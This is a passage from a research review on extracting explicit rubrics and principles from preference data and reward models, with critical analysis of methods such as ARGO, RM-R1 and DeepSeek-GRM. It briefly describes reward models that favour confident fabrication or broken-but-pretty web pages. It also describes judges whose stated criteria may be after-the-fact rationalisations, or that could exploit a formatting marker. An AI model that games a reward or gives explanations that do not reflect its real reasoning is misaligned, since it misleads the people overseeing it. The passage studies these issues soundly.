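*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the reward model with the extracted criteria. In its method, Auto-Rubric, a language model writes criteria for a single pair of answers, and a judge applies them to that pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the language model revises the criteria and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

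This produces many overlapping criteria. To choose a small, varied set R, the method turns each criterion into an embedding and maximises the coding rate,

½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

where E holds the embeddings as columns, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance. The value is larger when the embeddings point in different directions. For example, take embeddings of length 1 and ε² = 0.5. A single criterion has a coding rate of ½ log 3, or about 0.55. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.55, while adding a criterion at right angles to the first raises it to ½ log 4, or about 0.69. The method keeps adding the criterion that raises the rate most, and stops when the gain is too small.

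In the main experiments, the set of criteria stabilised after 70 preference pairs. It contained about 60 criteria, which the method grouped under five broad headings, each with specific points for the judge to check. Xie and colleagues give factual accuracy and logical coherence as examples of the kind of criteria they mean. With the rubric, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2. A Skywork reward model built on the same model and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%.

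Xie and colleagues conclude that the information in preference data is highly compressible, and that their method needs about 370,000 times less such data. The comparison leaves out the judge's earlier training, which accounts for most of its ability. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored about 74.4% without the rubric, so the 70 pairs contributed at most 6.5 points.

It's also unclear how much the criteria reflect the 70 choices. The method checks each criterion against the pair that produced it, then selects for variety, not for success at predicting the other choices. A language model prompted to explain why one answer is better will readily give accuracy as a reason, whether or not accuracy determined the choice. One could test this by reversing a random half of the 70 choices and extracting a new rubric. If the new rubric also included factual accuracy and helped the judge about as much, the criteria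 would come mainly from the language model. Inverse Constitutional AI partly guards against this problem by testing each principle across the dataset.

### Letting people correct the inferred reasons

Wojtowicz and colleagues' method for predicting choices from named dimensions, mentioned earlier, also uses reasons generated by a language model, but it weights them according to each person's choices. The method first samples pairs of options, some similar and some very different. A language model lists five reasons for choosing each option, without being shown anyone's choices, and then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. Next, it compares options on one dimension at a time, and a Bradley–Terry model converts the comparisons into scores. Finally, a regression for each dimension finds the direction in an embedding model's output that best predicts the scores.

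The team applied this to moral dilemmas, films, wines and answers written by language models. The 15 dimensions for answers include conciseness, structure, clarity, practicality and depth. Depth comes closest to completeness, and accuracy isn't among them. Its absence isn't informative, because the team prompted the language model to avoid general judgments of quality and list only tastes on which people might differ.

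These 15 dimensions capture only 6% of the variance for language-model answers, compared with 15% to 17% in the other three domains. To calculate this share, the team took the embeddings of 50 answers and considered the difference between two answers drawn at random. If C is the covariance matrix of such differences and V contains the 15 directions, adjusted to be at right angles to each other, the share is

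tr(VᵀCV) / tr(C)

where tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The denominator is the total variation between answers, and the numerator is the part that lies along the named directions. The best possible 15 directions would capture about 43%.

The paper calls this measure choice variance, but it doesn't use data on people's choices. If answers differ mostly in topic but people choose only by clarity, the named dimensions could capture 6% of the variance and still predict every choice, as long as clarity is one of them. Even dimensions that captured 90% could fail to predict any choices if people chose by something in the other 10%. The 6% therefore shows that language-model answers differ in many ways that the 15 named dimensions don't cover. It doesn't measure how well those dimensions explain preferences, which the team didn't test with people in this domain.

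It did so for moral dilemmas and films, in preregistered experiments with 450 and 449 participants. After each of the 20 choices, the model showed about a third of the participants in each experiment three inferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", each of which they could keep or remove. Another third could change each inference to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". When the model estimated how much each dimension mattered to a person, a penalty pulled the estimates towards that person's corrections.

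The table shows how much the corrections changed accuracy on choices held out from the fitting, compared with a model that used the same dimensions and no corrections. The team calculated the results twice, with the settings that ran during the sessions and with settings tuned afterwards on other participants:

| Type of correction | Dilemmas, tuned settings | Dilemmas, original settings | Films, tuned settings | Films, original settings |
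|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Choose one of five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The corrections improved prediction in three of the four cases with tuned settings, but with the original settings only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. People can evidently supply information about their reasons that 20 choices don't contain, but the benefit depends on how much weight the model gives the corrections.

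Participants also compared two summaries of their preferences, one based only on their choices and the other also on their corrections. On average they preferred the corrected summary in all four cases, including the one in which keeping or removing inferences about films had not improved prediction. So people's agreement with a description of their criteria is not enough to show that it predicts their choices better.

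## Getting the criteria in words from the trained judge

A list of principles can reproduce people's choices and still misdescribe a reward model trained on those choices. Researchers can describe the model more closely by fitting a rubric to its scores instead of to the people's choices. They can also build a judge that writes down its criteria before it gives a verdict.

### Fitting a rubric to a reward model

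Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI called ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. It uses only the reward model's scores and never looks inside. A separate language model, the judge, reads a rubric along with a prompt and two answers, reasons in writing, and gives a probability that the first answer is better. ARGO searches for the rubric that minimises

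E[KL(rm(y₁ > y₂ | x), llm(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric))]

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, rm is the reward model's probability that the first answer wins, llm is the judge's, and E is the average over pairs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier discussion of the training loss. For a single pair, with p for the reward model's probability and q for the judge's, it is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

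In the mitochondria example, the reward model gives answer A about a 90% chance of winning. Four possible estimates from the judge would score as follows:

| Judge's probability for A | KL divergence | Same choice as the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | No |

A rubric that puts the judge's probability for A near 100% does worse than one that puts it slightly too low, although the judge chooses A in both cases. The aim is to match the reward model's preference, whether or not that preference is correct. If the reward model had given the false answer B a 90% chance, the best rubric would lead the judge to prefer B.

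A third model, the policy, writes the rubrics. It is the only one of the three that changes during training, which repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of candidate rubrics, each with a set of criteria, descriptions of them and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the rubric's score is its average agreement with the reward model.
3. A reinforcement-learning update makes the policy more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
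4. A review of the latest attempts goes into a new prompt for the policy, with feedback on what worked and what didn't.

### Two groups of users

Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on two chat reward models. One had learned from Population A, a general group similar to ChatGPT's users. The other had learned from Population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The table lists the categories in one of the top-scoring rubrics for each, in their original order but with shortened names:

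| Place | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevance and directness | Exact deliverable with few extras |
| 2 | Concrete deliverables and examples | Factual and technical integrity |
| 3 | Helpfulness and proactivity | Constraints and output format |
| 4 | Accuracy and sound reasoning | Naturalness and fluency |
| 5 | Tone that matches the user's | Safety and ethics |
| 6 | Clarity and structure | Memory of the user's preferences |
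| 7 | Variety and creativity | – |
| 8 | Instructions and format | – |

Accuracy comes second on the list for Population B but only fourth on the list for Population A. In Population A's rubric, concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names are "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." Sodhi and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained against this reward model could learn to confidently produce exactly what users request while making up more of it.

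Other parts of the rubrics support this. Population A's reward model appears to favour answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident, and to penalise answers that refuse to guess. Population B's appears to penalise invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

Neither list has a category for completeness. The rubric for Population A has a note about answers that lack a requested structure, count or number of examples, and the one for Population B requires exact item counts. An earlier rubric for Population B mentions "completeness", but only in the description of a broader category, alongside directness and usefulness. So these rubrics mostly concern answers that leave out something the user explicitly requested, and reveal much less about answers that leave out something important the user didn't know to ask for.

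The two lists may also differ because the two populations saw different prompts and answers. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics reflect both this and differences in preference. If the experts had more conversations about sending emails, for instance, false claims about sent emails would matter more in their data even if both groups disliked them equally. Running ARGO on both reward models' scores for the same pairs would separate the two explanations.

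ARGO scores whole rubrics, so a high score doesn't show that any particular line is correct. A rubric could score well because of its first three categories even if its note about tone is false. One could delete a line and measure how much agreement falls, but testing the reward model directly would be more convincing. For example, the model could score pairs in which one answer is a concrete list with a small error and the other is accurate but abstract. If Population A's reward model usually scored the list higher, but by less as the errors became larger, that would support the rubric's claim about the trade-off.

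### Simpler rubrics and broken buttons

Population B's rubrics became simpler as training went on. In the first 200 steps, they often had elaborate rules for capping scores. For example, an answer with invented references could score no more than 3 overall, and one in the wrong language no more than 4. The published excerpt from steps 200 to 599 uses percentage weights instead, with 30% for task fulfilment, 20% for accuracy and 15% for concision. After step 600, most of the caps and weights disappeared, leaving the judge to determine how to combine the criteria.

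Agreement with the reward model rose sharply at about the times these styles changed. Sodhi and colleagues think the early rules were easy to misapply and that simpler rubrics generalise better. But the simpler rubrics are less informative about the reward model. "Accuracy counts for 20%" is a claim someone could check. It is vaguer to list accuracy second and let the judge decide how much it counts, and more of such a rubric's success may be due to the judge.

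The team also studied a reward model trained on human raters' comparisons of how web pages looked. The pages in each pair had the same content but different visual designs. In the rubrics, content quality, layout and typography had the most weight, while usability and reliable operation had less. In one example, the reward model ranked the page with the better layout higher even though its buttons were broken.

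This is a useful warning for anyone who plans to train a page-writing model on such a reward. The finding is unsurprising, because raters who compared appearance had little reason to penalise a broken button. The published example does at least show that the rubric matches the reward model's behaviour in one case.

### What 76% agreement means

For Population A, Sodhi and colleagues found that rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% held-out accuracy by the end of training, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' choices. They suggest that the reward model smooths out the noise in people's choices, which gives the rubrics a cleaner signal to fit.

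Whether the figures support this depends on which labels they used for the test, and they don't say for this comparison. In their main results, accuracy means agreement with the reward model on held-out pairs. If that is also true here, one set of rubrics was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, and the other on a different kind. A gap would then be unsurprising, and it wouldn't show which rubrics better describe what users want.

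If they tested each set of rubrics on its own kind of label, noise in the users' choices could produce much of the gap. In the InstructGPT data, two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If every labeller picks the majority's favourite with the same probability on every pair, that probability must be about 84% to produce that agreement. A rubric that matched the majority on 76% of pairs would then match a single labeller on about 67%. ChatGPT's users may be more or less consistent than those labellers, but two equally good rubrics could show a 9-point gap for this reason.

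The most interesting possibility is that they tested both sets of rubrics on the users' choices. Rubrics fitted to the reward model would then predict people's choices better than rubrics fitted to those choices, which would strongly support the idea that the reward model gives a cleaner signal. The published description is consistent with all three possibilities.

If the 76% does measure agreement with the reward model, the judge and the reward model disagree on about a quarter of pairs. Some of these disagreements are probably harmless because the reward model barely favors one answer, for example by giving it a 51% chance of being preferred. The judge may cause others by misapplying a correct rubric, for instance by missing a factual error. The rest could involve qualities that the rubric leaves out, including surface features that nobody thought to name.

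Sodhi and colleagues mention another likely source of disagreement. ARGO fits a single rubric to a whole domain, but a sales report and a legal document may need different standards. Separating the disagreements by the reward model's confidence would help distinguish these explanations. If many occurred on pairs where the reward model's confidence was above 90%, and a careful person found no mistake in how the judge had applied the rubric, the rubric would be missing something important.

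### How much the judge supplies by itself

The judge is a capable language model that would often agree with the reward model without any rubric. In the Inverse Constitutional AI paper, for example, GPT-4o matched the AlpacaEval annotators without a constitution.

Sodhi and colleagues don't report how often their judge agrees with the reward models when it has no rubric or a generic one. If it agreed with Population A's reward model on 72% of pairs when told only to pick the better answer, the learned rubric would have added only 4 points, and the judge might apply most of the listed criteria anyway. If it agreed on 55%, the rubric would account for most of the improvement over guessing.

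The rise in agreement during training shows that the rubric's wording matters to some extent. The 64% figure would also show this if it measures agreement with the reward model, because the same method would then have done 12 points better with one target than with the other. Neither result replaces the missing baseline, because a rubric fitted to users' choices isn't generic, and an early rubric with awkward rules for capping scores could do worse than no rubric.

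Another test would be to swap the rubrics. If the judge agreed with Population B's reward model nearly as often when using Population A's rubric as when using Population B's, the differences between the rubrics would explain little about the scores.

### Judges that write their own criteria

Judges that give their verdicts in words can also write their own criteria. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a recent trend towards judges that state their criteria before evaluating an answer. Its examples of judges that generate these criteria themselves include RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM.

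In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters to compare two answers. The prompt instructs the judge to first classify the task. For chat, the judge writes a rubric, weights each item, justifies its choices, and then compares the answers. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and evaluates both answers on "correctness, completeness, and reasoning quality". So when RM-R1 mentions completeness in evaluating a proof, it is repeating a criterion from its prompt.

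The chat rubrics of three of the six RM-R1 models have another outside source, a set of just under 9,000 example judgments written by other models. These three started from ordinary instruction-tuned models and learned to imitate the examples before reinforcement learning. The other three started from models already trained to reason at length and skipped this step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the examples, and about a quarter of its drafts reached the wrong verdict. For those roughly 2,000 examples, OpenAI's o3 received the draft and the correct verdict, then wrote a new explanation supporting that verdict.

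The reinforcement-learning stage used about 64,000 preference pairs for the three models that had learned from examples. The judge received a reward of +1 if its final choice matched the recorded preference and −1 if it didn't, regardless of the quality of its rubric. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model helped preserve what the judge had learned from the examples.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, used a similar reward for DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. In the first stage of training, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote criteria and critiques for each set of answers, up to three times. The team discarded attempts that scored the wrong answer highest, and sets that the model got right every time. For some data, they put the correct choice in the prompt. They noticed that critiques written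 with this hint sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

In the second stage, DeepSeek-GRM received a reward of +1 for giving the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on the criteria either. The prompt contains four general criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and an instruction to add more for the particular question. The top band for usefulness requires comprehensive and accurate information, and the top band for detail requires coverage of every aspect of the issue. The judge is therefore given both accuracy and completeness before it writes any criteria of its own.

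Chen and colleagues removed about 30% of the Skywork preference collection from RM-R1's training data because the rejected answers in that part consistently contained a formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked. If they had kept it, a judge could have earned +1 on these pairs by looking for the marker, while writing a sensible rubric about accuracy each time. The reward depends only on the verdict, so it would not have shown that the verdicts weren't based on the rubrics.

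### Rules from a model's explanations

Written reasoning can also supply rules for training other models. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 pairs of answers, told it which answer in each pair had won, and had it explain why. DeepSeek-R1 then extracted rules from each chain of reasoning and merged the duplicates, which reduced the set to 1% or 2% of its original size. One set of rules came from only 256 UltraFeedback pairs.

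A smaller language model checks an answer against each rule and replies yes or no. The share of rules the answer satisfies is rescaled and added to the score from an ordinary reward model to give the final reward. The rules therefore supplement the reward model rather than describe it. They are DeepSeek-R1's explanations of recorded choices, so they share the weakness of principles extracted from data alone.

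Wang and Xiong tested each rule on the pairs where it favoured one answer and found that the rules generally agreed with the recorded preferences. Agreement was higher for rules from MT-Bench, where the preferences come from human experts, than for rules from UltraFeedback, where they come from a language model. Wang and Xiong take this as a sign that the method works better on human data. But they tested the MT-Bench rules on the full set of judgments, which seems to include those for the 40 questions used to extract the rules.

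They also repeated the yes-or-no checks 100 times on a few dozen answers. On average, 83.6% of the replies matched the more common reply for the UltraFeedback rules, and 82.5% did for the MT-Bench rules. They describe this as a high degree of consistency, but the lowest possible figure is 50%, and about one reply in six went against the majority even though the rule, the answer and the checking model stayed the same.

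A Llama model trained with the extra reward did better than the baselines. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 21.6%, compared with 16.8% for the best alternative. Some of that gain may not come from the extracted rules, because the team also changed the checking prompt so that an answer satisfied a rule only if it was concise. A control that used unrelated rules but still required concision would show how much the extracted rules contributed.

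### Whether the stated criteria affect the verdict

A judge that writes sensible criteria might still base its choices on something else. Chen and colleagues describe RM-R1 as faithfully following its rubrics, but their evidence is a case study in which a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40% and comprehensiveness 30%, then rejects one answer partly because vision loss isn't a typical symptom. This objection is doubtful, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. The explanation fits the verdict, but it could have been written to justify a choice already made.

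Their other experiments measure how much the rubrics improve accuracy. They trained several versions of the 32-billion-parameter judge and tested them on RewardBench:

| Version | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without rubrics | 89.5 |
| The same, with rubrics | 90.1 |
| The same, with tasks also sorted into chat and reasoning | 90.8 |
| Full RM-R1, with example judgments | 91.4 |

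Reinforcement learning without rubrics accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Telling the judge to write rubrics added 0.6 points, about the standard error of a single score, so the rubrics may have made no difference on this benchmark.

In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same base model to give a verdict without written reasoning. This model scored close to RM-R1 on RewardBench (90.9 against 91.4) but lower on RM-Bench (75.4 against 79.1) and on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness (65.9 against 73.0). Written reasoning and reinforcement learning together clearly help on RM-Bench and RMB. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria, because the reasoning also includes worked solutions and comments on each answer.

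Liu and colleagues have a more direct test for DeepSeek-GRM, which they compared with a version that didn't generate criteria. They also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model from the same base model on nearly the same preference data. The table gives accuracy in percent. PPE is a benchmark with one part on people's preferences and another on answers that a program can check:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-GRM | Without generated criteria | Bradley–Terry reward model |
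|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| PPE, preferences | 64.7 | 62.8 | 68.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 59.8 | 58.2 | 66.7 |
| RMB | 69.0 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| Average | 69.9 | 67.5 | 68.6 |

Generating criteria raised the judge's score on every benchmark, by 2.4 points on average. This is decent evidence that the criteria affect some verdicts, although part of the gain could come from the extra text letting the judge reason at greater length.

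The row for correctness is the most relevant to accuracy. There, the Bradley–Terry model, which writes nothing, scored almost 7 points higher than the judge that writes its criteria. When DeepSeek-GRM was given a reference answer for each question, its score rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. So the judge could apply a standard of correctness once it had the right answer, and its main difficulty was finding that answer.

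Liu and colleagues also tested each model with the other's criteria. GPT-4o scored 76.1% on RewardBench's hard chat questions with no criteria, 75.9% with its own, and 78.1% with DeepSeek-GRM's. DeepSeek-GRM scored 78.3% with its own criteria and 77.0% with a selection of GPT-4o's. With 456 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

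Gemma-2-27B, a weaker judge, changed more. It scored 59.1% with no criteria, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with a selection of GPT-4o's criteria. The researchers made that selection by keeping the criteria that led to the right choice. Criteria written for one pair can hint at the winner, for example by asking for a feature that only one answer has, so some of the gain from 64.0% to 68.0% may come from the selection.

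Accuracy is also an indirect measure of the criteria's influence. If new criteria changed 20% of a judge's verdicts, half for the better and half for the worse, its accuracy would stay the same. A better measure would be the share of verdicts that change.

Liu and colleagues also trained a judge of a different design, CLoud, which writes a critique and then outputs a numerical score directly instead of writing it as text. When they sampled eight critiques for each answer and averaged the scores, overall accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 68.8%. They attribute the small gain to scores that hardly varied even though the critiques changed a lot. They don't quantify either variation, but if their description is right, the score depended very little on what the critique said.

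DeepSeek-GRM's scores vary more from one attempt to the next, but they don't always follow from its criteria. In one of the published failures, a user complains that the prices in a table of cryptocurrencies are wrong. One reply admits that it has no access to live prices and explains how to look them up. The other apologises and gives a new set of figures. DeepSeek-GRM's criteria and comments come to this:

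| Criterion | Weight | Reply that the judge favoured on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of real-time prices | 30% | New figures |
| Updated table | 15% | New figures |
| Guidance on analysis | 20% | Explanation |
| Clarity and structure | 15% | Explanation |
| Risk disclosure | 10% | Neither |
| Recommended resources | 10% | Neither |

The reply with new figures is ahead on criteria worth 45%, and the explanation on criteria worth 35%. The reply with new figures should therefore score higher, unless the gaps in guidance and clarity were much larger than the others. But the judge gave it 5 and the explanation 7, which doesn't follow from the stated weights. Preferring the explanation may well be wiser, although the benchmark's label favors the new figures. The judge also gave the new figures credit for accuracy when it had no way to check the prices, so its "accuracy" criterion seems to have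 measured only whether the reply contained prices.

One failure can't show how common such mismatches are. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors from each benchmark and found that the criteria were usually reasonable. They report that most failures came from critiques that needed more expertise or more careful checking, and that badly chosen weights sometimes led to the wrong result.

Another way to make criteria matter is to build them into the training reward. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a principle, such as a preference for clear and concise language, and trains it to rank answers by that principle. Agreement with the correct ranking makes up 85% of the reward, and the format and consistency of the judge's output make up the other 15%. The correct ranking depends on the principle, so a judge that ignored it would lose reward. RM-R1 isn't penalized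 for ignoring its rubric, because the recorded preference is the same whatever rubric it writes. However, a judge trained the *RewardAnything* way follows criteria from its users and doesn't reveal which criteria a set of preferences was based on.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 annotations of how AI agents handle private information, each with a written explanation of the person's reasons. They report that language-model judges become more reliable when they are given these annotations for other answers to the same prompt. The improvement can't be credited to the explanations alone, because the annotations also include each person's preference and labels for leaked or omitted information.

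To test directly whether the rubric that a judge like RM-R1 writes affects its verdict, an experimenter could stop the judge after it writes the rubric, replace "accuracy, 40%" with "friendliness, 40%", and let it finish. The experimenter would count how often the verdict changed on pairs where the friendlier answer is the less accurate one, and compare that with how often it changed when the rubric was reworded without changing its meaning. Many more changes after the substitution would show that the written criteria influence the verdict.

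Even then, the judge might ordinarily pick a winner first and write a rubric to fit it, since both RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM read the answers before they write any criteria. To rule this out, researchers could have the judge write its rubric from the prompt alone, before it reads the answers. If its verdicts and accuracy stayed about the same, the rubric could not have been written to fit a winner it had already picked.

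## Why a written list of criteria may not be the rule the model follows

If a list of criteria doesn't specify what each one means or which to follow when they conflict, the judge applying it has to decide, usually in a way that nobody has written down. The list may therefore predict the judge's choices well partly because of decisions that aren't in it.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used constitutions extracted from people's choices to measure how much a list of criteria leaves undecided. Findeis, a co-author, was also first author of the Inverse Constitutional AI paper.

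### Three roles

Clifford and colleagues divide the process into three roles. A discoverer reads pairs of answers with the recorded choices and proposes principles. An annotator applies each principle to each pair and votes for answer A, answer B, or neither if the principle doesn't apply. An executor produces the final choice.

In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model fills all three roles. As executor, it reads the whole list and the two answers, then replies "A" or "B". It doesn't use the annotator's votes or explain how it weighed the principles. The team compared it with executors whose rules anyone can check. One, majority vote, picks the answer with more votes. Another, strict priority, ranks the principles by how often each one matched the choices in the training data, then follows the highest-ranked principle that applies.

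These rules can give different results from the same votes. Suppose a constitution has three principles, which tell the judge to choose the more accurate answer, the more complete answer and the shorter answer. Strict priority ranks them in that order, and majority vote settles ties in favour of A, as it does in the study:

| Pair | Accuracy | Completeness | Brevity | Majority vote | Strict priority | Person's choice |
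|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B | B | A | B |
| 3 | Equal | B | A | A (tie) | B | B |
| 4 | B | Equal | B | B | B | B |

The two executors disagree on pairs 2 and 3, yet each matches three of the person's four choices. A less accurate answer can win under majority vote but never under strict priority. In pair 2, for example, B wins the majority vote despite containing an error, because it covers more in fewer words. Someone who read only the three principles could not tell whether a less accurate answer can win.

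### How often the executors disagree

Clifford and colleagues ran the comparison on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with six language models, for 18 combinations of model and dataset. Each constitution had 30 principles. They also tried two executors that learn how to combine the votes: a single decision tree and a collection of many small trees. The table gives average percentages on pairs held out from the same datasets. "Refined" principles come from an improved extraction method described below.

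| Executor | Matches people's choices, original principles | Matches people's choices, refined | Agrees with language model, original | Agrees with language model, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Strict priority | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Many small trees | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Single decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

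With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote agree on 73.4% of pairs, compared with 50% if both guessed at random. The figures in the table imply that when they disagree, the language model's choice matches the human preference about 57% of the time. The language model is therefore using something beyond the written list that works slightly better than counting votes, but the list doesn't show what it is.

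Not all of this disagreement comes from how the executors combine principles. Majority vote and strict priority use the same votes, and they agree on 83.4% of pairs. The language model reads the principles itself, so it may also interpret them differently from the annotator. Its published prompt includes the user's question, while the annotator's prompt has places only for the two answers and the principles. Unless the text of each answer included the question, the language model had more information than the annotator.

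As with ARGO, no one has published a baseline for the judge without written criteria, so much of the 64.5% may come from preferences the language models already had.

The single decision tree did worst, and the team proved a result that helps explain why. A decision tree is a flowchart that checks one vote at a time. To reach a reliable verdict that A has the majority among d principles (with d odd), it must have checked at least (d + 1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise the unchecked votes could give B the majority. Each endpoint therefore covers few of the possible combinations of votes, and the tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints. For 29 principles that is 16,384, compared with 59 for strict priority.

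A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to look like a ranking of principles, even if the judge it describes decides by majority vote among them. This fits the experiments, where the single trees with refined principles agreed with strict priority on 95.5% of pairs and with majority vote on 83.7%.

### Different readings of the same principle

Different language models also apply the same principle differently. Clifford and colleagues took ten of the original principles from each of the six models and had all six models annotate pairs of answers with them. When two models both marked a principle as applying to a pair, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time. When one model annotated the same principles twice, its annotations matched 80.5% of the time.

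So about 8 points of the disagreement come from differences between models, and the larger part comes from each model's inconsistency with itself. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average. The other five agree about 75% of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agree 79.9% of the time, which is close to the average rate at which a model agrees with itself. Capable models may therefore share most of their readings, although the team doesn't report self-agreement for each model.

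Some of these differences arise because the wording of the criteria is ambiguous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a detailed rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification". People from different political traditions understand these terms differently, and a judge has to choose one reading to produce a score. "Complete" is also ambiguous, though less so. Only one of the two definitions of coverage described earlier penalises padding, so two judges could both prefer the more complete summary and still disagree about a padded one.

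### What refinement improved

The refined principles come from a method that Clifford and colleagues call ICAI+. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs and drops those that rarely apply or rarely match people's choices. If a principle does only moderately well, the discoverer rewrites it using examples of where it succeeded and failed. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions, as in preferring specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

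Refining the principles raised the agreement between the language model and majority vote from 73.4% to 78.4%. The language model's match with people's choices rose by only 1 point, which is within the margin of error, while majority vote's rose by 3.9 points, to nearly the same level. With good enough principles, a rule that anyone can check can therefore match people's choices about as well as an opaque language model.

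The original principles did badly under majority vote partly because many of them fitted chance patterns in the training data. One original principle for AlpacaEval, for example, favours answers with more specific hashtags. In the constitution that DeepSeek v3.1 extracted from AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to about 2 of the 520 training pairs. The median success rate was 100% on training pairs but about 60% on test pairs.

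After refinement, different models agreed only slightly more often on what a principle favours (73.0%, up from 72.2%). They agreed slightly less often than before on whether a principle applied at all, probably because exceptions make a principle harder to apply.

### Different lists that predict equally well

If two different lists of criteria reproduce the same choices equally well, we can't tell from their accuracy which one describes the reasons for those choices. Clifford and colleagues found such a case in PRISM. DeepSeek's list includes expressing understanding of the user's concern, attending to relationships and fully embodying a character's traits. GPT-4o-mini's includes inviting the user to say more, giving practical advice on cash flow and not mentioning earlier recipe failures. When language models applied the lists, the first matched 65.7% of people's choices and the second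 66.0%.

The lists may be less equal than these scores suggest. Under majority vote, DeepSeek's list matched 65.2% of choices and GPT-4o-mini's matched 60.8%. With 400 test pairs, that gap could be due to chance, but it would also appear if GPT-4o-mini's own judgment had made up for a weaker list in those scores.

In a published example of the AlpacaEval lists, the first ten original principles cover things such as professional language, bullet points and code examples, and none mentions accuracy. The first refined principle is to prefer the answer with "the most correct and complete essential information", unless excessive detail obscures accuracy. Both lists come from the same people's choices, so whether accuracy appears near the top can depend on the extraction method as well as on what people preferred. Even the refined principle doesn't determine which answer wins when one is more correct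 and the other more complete.

### Paramorphic models

Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier, when they tried to describe how clinicians reach their judgments. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) fitted a weighted sum of the available information to each judge's ratings. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. The weighted sum had a correlation of 0.948 with those ratings. This was higher than the reliability of the ratings themselves, which was 0.876 when the judge repeated them several days later.

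Hoffman argued that even perfect prediction of a judge's ratings would not reveal the judge's mental process. Suppose the formula X + Y predicts the ratings. The formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because it equals X + Y whenever that sum isn't negative. The ratings give no reason to think the judge uses one formula instead of the other.

He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures, which the chemical formula doesn't show. A paramorphic model of a judge similarly predicts the judgments without showing how the judge makes them.

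Hoffman also asked judges to divide 100 points among the sources of information to show how much weight they gave each one. The judge whom the weighted sum predicted so well reported weights that differed noticeably from the fitted ones. Another judge was harder to predict but reported weights closer to the fitted ones.

A psychologist who rated people's sociability gave a much more elaborate account, in which some test scores mattered only when another score was also extreme. A model based on that account correlated at 0.88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91. Hoffman warned against generalising from one person. Still, these cases are a reason to be cautious when language models write out their own criteria and weights, since a fluent account of a judgment can be less accurate than a simple formula.

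### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) distinguishes behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that is guided by it. He imagines two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books. The books contain different rules but allow exactly the same sentences, so the pupils all speak alike. Both sets of rules fit the speech of every pupil and of native speakers, but each set guides only the pupils who learned from it.

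Quine distinguishes a rule that fits behavior, meaning that it describes the behavior correctly, from a rule that guides behavior, meaning that it helps cause the behavior. He adds that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. By that standard, no rubric guides an ordinary reward model, because the model outputs only a number. A judge that writes a rubric before its verdict can state its rule, but the rubric guides the verdict only if it also helps cause that verdict.

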